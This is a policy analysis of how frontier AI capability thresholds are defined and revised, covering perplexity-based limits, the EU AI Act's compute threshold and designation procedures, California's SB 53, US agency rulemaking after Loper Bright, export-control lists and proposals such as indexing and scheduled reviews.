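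Estimates of how much the wait would delay AI progress assume a strict trigger. Lifland modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days for every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. It delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from Lifland's group and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because researchers keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly behind the newest. If the trigger let small improvements through, the approved model would be even closer to the newest, and the delay would be shorter. Both estimates depend on the same uncertain model, but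 the argument that a looser trigger would shorten the delay does not.

All four comparisons also need a scale that covers models built years apart, and the third needs one that covers models from different companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would use it to set fixed limits that companies promise not to cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If the logarithm is natural, a model at that level is about as uncertain at each token as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

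Perplexity does not saturate as an exam does, but it is averaged over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its figure. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their averages are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second has passed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference.

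A harder problem is that the measure covers only pretraining and leaves out reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes this omission, though it calls the measure an excellent research tool. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for the measure), so o3 would have counted as no stronger than GPT-4o under a trigger based on it. Companies under such a limit would have good reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

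Developers could also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe that one could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text less well, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good alongside other measures.

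OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, as Parekh reports in a second post. Unaided human ability hardly changes from year to year, so a limit based on it would be nearly fixed. If "people" includes people working with AI, the limit would rise as AI improves.

### A fixed floor with a moving top tier

A fixed threshold suits a known danger. Once evaluators know that a model can help amateurs make a weapon, the danger does not depend on how the model ranks against others. Dangers that nobody has thought of are most likely to appear first in the most capable models, so the search for them should use a relative threshold that covers the leading models at the time.

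A rule can combine fixed and relative thresholds. Suppose every model that can give serious help with a known weapon must have classifiers and secure weights, however many other models can do the same. Suppose also that any model within five points of the best on a general index must undergo open-ended testing by outsiders. If the best model scores 160, the top tier starts at 155. If the top score then rises by 14 points a year, the recent rate measured by Epoch AI, a year later the best model scores 174 and the top tier starts at 169. The old leader no longer needs the extra tests but must keep its classifiers and secure weights. The number of models in open-ended testing stays manageable, and no company can escape the basic safeguards by pointing to a stronger or more careless rival.

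The EU code similarly requires a company to define at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the company must add another above it, but the lower tiers can stay the same. The company measures the tiers against its own model, which it can test, rather than against rivals' unreleased models.

To set a legal top tier that covers several companies, regulators need information about unreleased models, because the strongest model at any time may be one that a company uses only internally. If they looked only at released models, they would set the tier too low and spend part of their effort on models no longer near the frontier. They would also miss the internal model, which is the most likely to have an ability that nobody has tested for.

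## Who may change a definition, and by what procedure

A top tier that follows the best models works only if somebody keeps updating it, and even a fixed threshold may turn out to be too high or too low. The table compares five procedures for changing a capability definition.

| Definition | Who decides | How fast | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | Technical developments, such as more efficient training |
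| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | As fast as a new statute | The department's report and whatever else legislators consider |
| US federal agency rule | The agency, within limits set by Congress and the courts | Several months to several years, unless the agency can skip steps | Public comments, and often a review of costs and benefits |
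| Wassenaar control lists | All 42 member states, by consensus | Normally once a year | Members' proposals and technical discussions |
| Company safety policy | The company | At once | The company's own judgement |

All five procedures allow a change in either direction and leave the old definition in force if nobody acts. Delay therefore helps whoever benefits from the old wording. For example, if a control list lacks a new technology, companies that sell that technology benefit until the list is revised.

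### How a model enters or leaves the EU's top category

Most models enter the EU's systemic-risk category because they are presumed to belong there once their training exceeds 10^25 operations. The law nevertheless calls for judging their capabilities with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are insufficient, the Commission must reject them. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission's guidelines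 also require the provider to base its case on the model's capabilities.

This is hard to do on time. A provider that notifies the Commission before training has no model to test, so Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the planned model with existing ones. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The procedure can handle a few unusual models, but it is a poor remedy for a threshold that has become too low for the whole field, because the Commission would have to judge one "exceptional" case after another.

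According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold complements the presumption and is meant for models with equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must make an overall assessment using the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. According to the copy of the annex published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

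Suppose a provider distils a model using 3 × 10^24 operations, and 12,000 European businesses register to use it. The model is below the compute threshold but above the threshold for business users. It enters the systemic-risk category only if the Commission weighs the other criteria and decides to designate it. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only with new, objective and detailed reasons.

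Outside experts can prompt a designation. A scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category (European Commission, *Article 90*). The panel has 60 members (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*), and an alert needs a simple majority of them, or at least 31 votes (SpringLex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*). The Commission then decides whether to investigate.

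The panel started late. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but a year later the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said the panel had only "recently held its first meeting". On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about self-improving AI and incidents in which people lost control of models. The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November, mentions no alert.

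### Changing the threshold itself

To move the 10^25 threshold, the Commission has to adopt a delegated act, a measure that lets it amend non-essential parts of a law without new legislation. The steps are:

1. The Commission adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council.
2. Each of them has three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three.
3. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both say early that they will not object.

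The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, or by about half every three months (5^0.25 ≈ 1.5), and they more than double in six. A wait of three to six months is short compared with the years a new EU law usually takes, but the Commission still has to write the act for the technology that will exist when it takes effect.

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Of the two developments the article gives as examples, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs more common.

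The Act sets no schedule for the Commission to decide whether a change is necessary, but it requires the Commission to review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission published its latest report on those lists by June 2026, according to *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a notice on a Portuguese government website.

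### The dispute over updating the EU threshold

In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who now sits on the scientific panel, also supported a revision. The Commission preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital rules.

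Governments that want to help their own companies and experts who want regulators to concentrate on the most advanced models can both favour a higher threshold. Raising it to 10^26 operations, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would keep the definition up to date by ending the presumption for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which are no longer among the best models. But it would also end the presumption for a new reasoning model trained efficiently with 5 × 10^25 operations, however capable it was. The Commission would then have to designate that model individually.

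An internal Commission note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold a priority but gave low priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). These priorities fit poorly together, because a higher threshold would leave more models to individual designation and so make the criteria for designation more important.

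By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although governments and experts had urged one. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union could have settled the matter themselves when they amended the Act in July. They rewrote the definition of a safety component but did not change Articles 51, 52 or 90 or Annex XIII. They restated the rules on delegated acts, mainly to add new powers, and left the Commission's power over the threshold as it was. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

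The threshold was therefore still 10^25 when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The AI Office's evaluation unit then had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, so the unit had about one person per model, not counting later releases. The July amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure. Hiring more evaluators would relieve some of the pressure to raise the threshold.

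The Commission had some reasons to wait. Companies plan large training runs months ahead and benefit from a stable threshold. The Commission also says that the AI Office has been receiving information from providers and holding technical discussions with them since August 2025, which should give it better evidence than outsiders have. But companies cannot plan around an update that the Commission has neither adopted nor ruled out. A public decision to keep the threshold at 10^25 for another year would have given them more certainty.

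### Yearly advice in California and New York

California reviews its definitions on a fixed schedule, which the EU threshold lacks. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after, on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

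The department can only recommend changes. If it concluded that the threshold of 10^26 operations should be 10^27, or that efficient models below 10^26 should also be covered, the legislature would still have to pass a new statute and the governor would have to sign it. A yearly report at least makes the problem harder for legislators to ignore, because the state's own experts will have put it in writing.

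California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have given officials more power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that the state's Government Operations Agency could have set the compute thresholds itself from 2027. If it had not, the original thresholds would have stayed in force. But the agency could not have changed the bill's $100 million cost floor. As computation got cheaper, models above the compute thresholds could have cost less than that to train and so fallen outside the definition.

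New York's RAISE Act sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish yearly reports. As in California, the reports do not by themselves change the statute's threshold.

### US agencies after Loper Bright

Congress can write a general definition into a statute and let an agency fill in the details, which the agency can later change without a new law. To set or change them, the agency usually publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule. This still takes several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several more months for economically significant rules. The final rule takes effect at least 30 to 60 days after publication.

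An agency can skip some of these steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security did so in October 2023, when it waived the normal 30-day wait for part of its new chip controls. Congress has also exempted most export control rules from the ordinary procedure, which helps explain how the bureau could rewrite its chip limits so often. A federal agency that regulated AI models under an ordinary statute would not have that exemption unless Congress granted it.

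The agency's definition also has to survive any challenge in court. For forty years, the *Chevron* doctrine required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and an agency's interpretation now prevails only if it persuades the judges.

In 2011, for example, a court upheld the Department of Energy's definition of small electric motors over the manufacturers' because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. The statute did not expressly authorise the department to define these motors, so a court today could compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better. The department would be less likely to win, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

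Congress can avoid much of this risk by expressly telling an agency to define a term and keep the definition up to date, but it has to decide how much freedom to give the agency. Suppose a federal law covered any model that performs as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, and let an agency publish each year the amount of computation needed to match that performance. The agency could lower the figure as training became more efficient. If reasoning models then made training compute a poor guide to a model's ability, the agency might have no authority to use a different measure.

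A very broad authorisation would solve that problem but create others. The Constitution requires Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935, but some commentators expect the test to become stricter. Under the newer "major questions" doctrine, courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that courts would "play a commanding role" in deciding which rules constrain AI. The paper calls this somewhat overstated, because express authorisations remain valid. Agencies may still choose narrower definitions than they otherwise would, to avoid being sued.

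### Consensus lists, company policies and the price of easy change

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, including Russia, revise its control lists by consensus. Russia has reportedly blocked many updates since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States bypassed the Arrangement and adopted controls, coordinated with allied governments, on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other technologies. It waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with equivalent controls. This kept those countries' lists current, but exporters now have to check several national lists that may differ in detail and timing. Consensus can work when the country holding out also wants something, as when Russia got some of its own entries into the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2019.

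Companies, by contrast, can amend their safety policies whenever they like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done so, both to fix unworkable thresholds and to drop inconvenient ones. Even SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve a change.

A definition that is easy to change can be kept current, but no decision about it is final, so everyone affected has a reason to keep lobbying. A company that planned around the April 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20, for instance, would have found its plans out of date by July. Lobbying can loosen or tighten a rule, but companies are usually better organised to ask for a looser one than the public is to ask for a stricter one. This is because a threshold's costs fall on a few large companies that know what it costs them, while its benefits are spread over millions of people who mostly have never heard of it.

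Making a definition hard to change protects it from this pressure and lets companies plan, but also lets it become outdated. Yet the formal difficulty of a procedure doesn't reliably predict whether the definition will change. The European Commission can raise its threshold without new legislation, and both governments and experts wanted it to, but it did not. In the late 1990s, American export officials had to wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before a new notice level took effect, but they still raised it repeatedly. The EU procedure sets no deadline, so the Commission can lawfully postpone a controversial decision indefinitely.

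### Proposals for keeping a definition current

**Automatic indexing** updates a threshold by formula, so nobody has to decide on each change. Erben and colleagues consider setting the EU threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. The largest on Epoch AI's list used about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would give a threshold of 5 × 10^25. But one rough outside estimate puts Anthropic's Mythos at 10^27. If regulators accepted that estimate, the threshold would double to 10^26. A leading company could therefore influence its smaller rivals' duties by choosing when to disclose the size of a training run, and the rivals could not be sure which rules would apply to them. The index would also miss models that became more capable through better algorithms.

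An index based on the general growth trend would be harder for one company to influence, but errors in the assumed growth rate would compound. Suppose the EU had indexed its threshold of 10^25 from December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act. After three years the threshold would be 6.4 × 10^26 at fourfold annual growth, 1.25 × 10^27 at fivefold and 2.2 × 10^27 at sixfold. All three exceed the largest training run on Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025. The threshold could easily have overtaken the frontier and left very few models covered.

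Another kind of self-adjusting definition depends on **what regulators already know**. The US Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and the law treats any chemical not on the list as new. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a law could define frontier models similarly, so that a model would leave the category once regulators understood its abilities and risks. This approach suits a law meant to find unknown dangers. But officials would need a test for when they understood a model well enough, and companies would press them to decide early that they did. Understanding a danger does not remove it, so a model that left the category would still need safeguards against the dangers regulators had found.

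**Scheduled reviews** force officials to look at the evidence. Erben and colleagues suggest two a year, so regulators would have to allow for training compute roughly doubling between reviews. They also propose publishing a non-binding forecast of future thresholds, because a training run typically takes two to six months and companies need to know which rules will apply when it ends. However, companies may time their releases and disclosures around the reviews, and a breakthrough may come just after one. An emergency procedure would help with the second problem. In the EU, if the Parliament or the Council used the full six-month objection period, the next review would be due before the last change had taken effect.

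**Expiry dates** put more pressure on legislators than a review does, because the rule lapses if they do nothing. But this also lets opponents end the rule just by delaying. Congress let the main US export control statute expire in 1994 and again in 2001, and for most of the time until 2018 presidents kept the controls in force with emergency powers. SB 1047 had a milder version, in which the agency was supposed to replace the first thresholds by 2027 but the old ones would continue if it didn't. This avoids a gap in the law but removes most of the pressure to act. Legislators could instead make the fallback unwelcome to whoever is likely to cause the delay, for instance by having a stricter threshold apply automatically if companies' objections hold up a revision. They would need to be confident that the stricter threshold was workable, because it might take effect.

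**A standing technical body** is the option that Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer. Its staff could follow training methods continuously and would not have to relearn the subject for each review. But the body would need many experts, whom regulators find hard to hire, and companies would not know when a definition might change. A minimum interval between changes would reduce that uncertainty. Keeping the body independent would also be difficult, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them, or hope to. The EU requires the members of its scientific panel, most of whom work in universities, to publish declarations of interest.

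Technical experts can estimate how many models a threshold would cover and how capable those models are, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept or how large a burden companies should bear. The EU leaves those choices to the Commission, subject to a veto by elected legislators and national governments. The expert panel can warn the Commission about a particular model, but the alert procedure does not oblige the Commission to respond if the panel concludes that the threshold itself is wrong.
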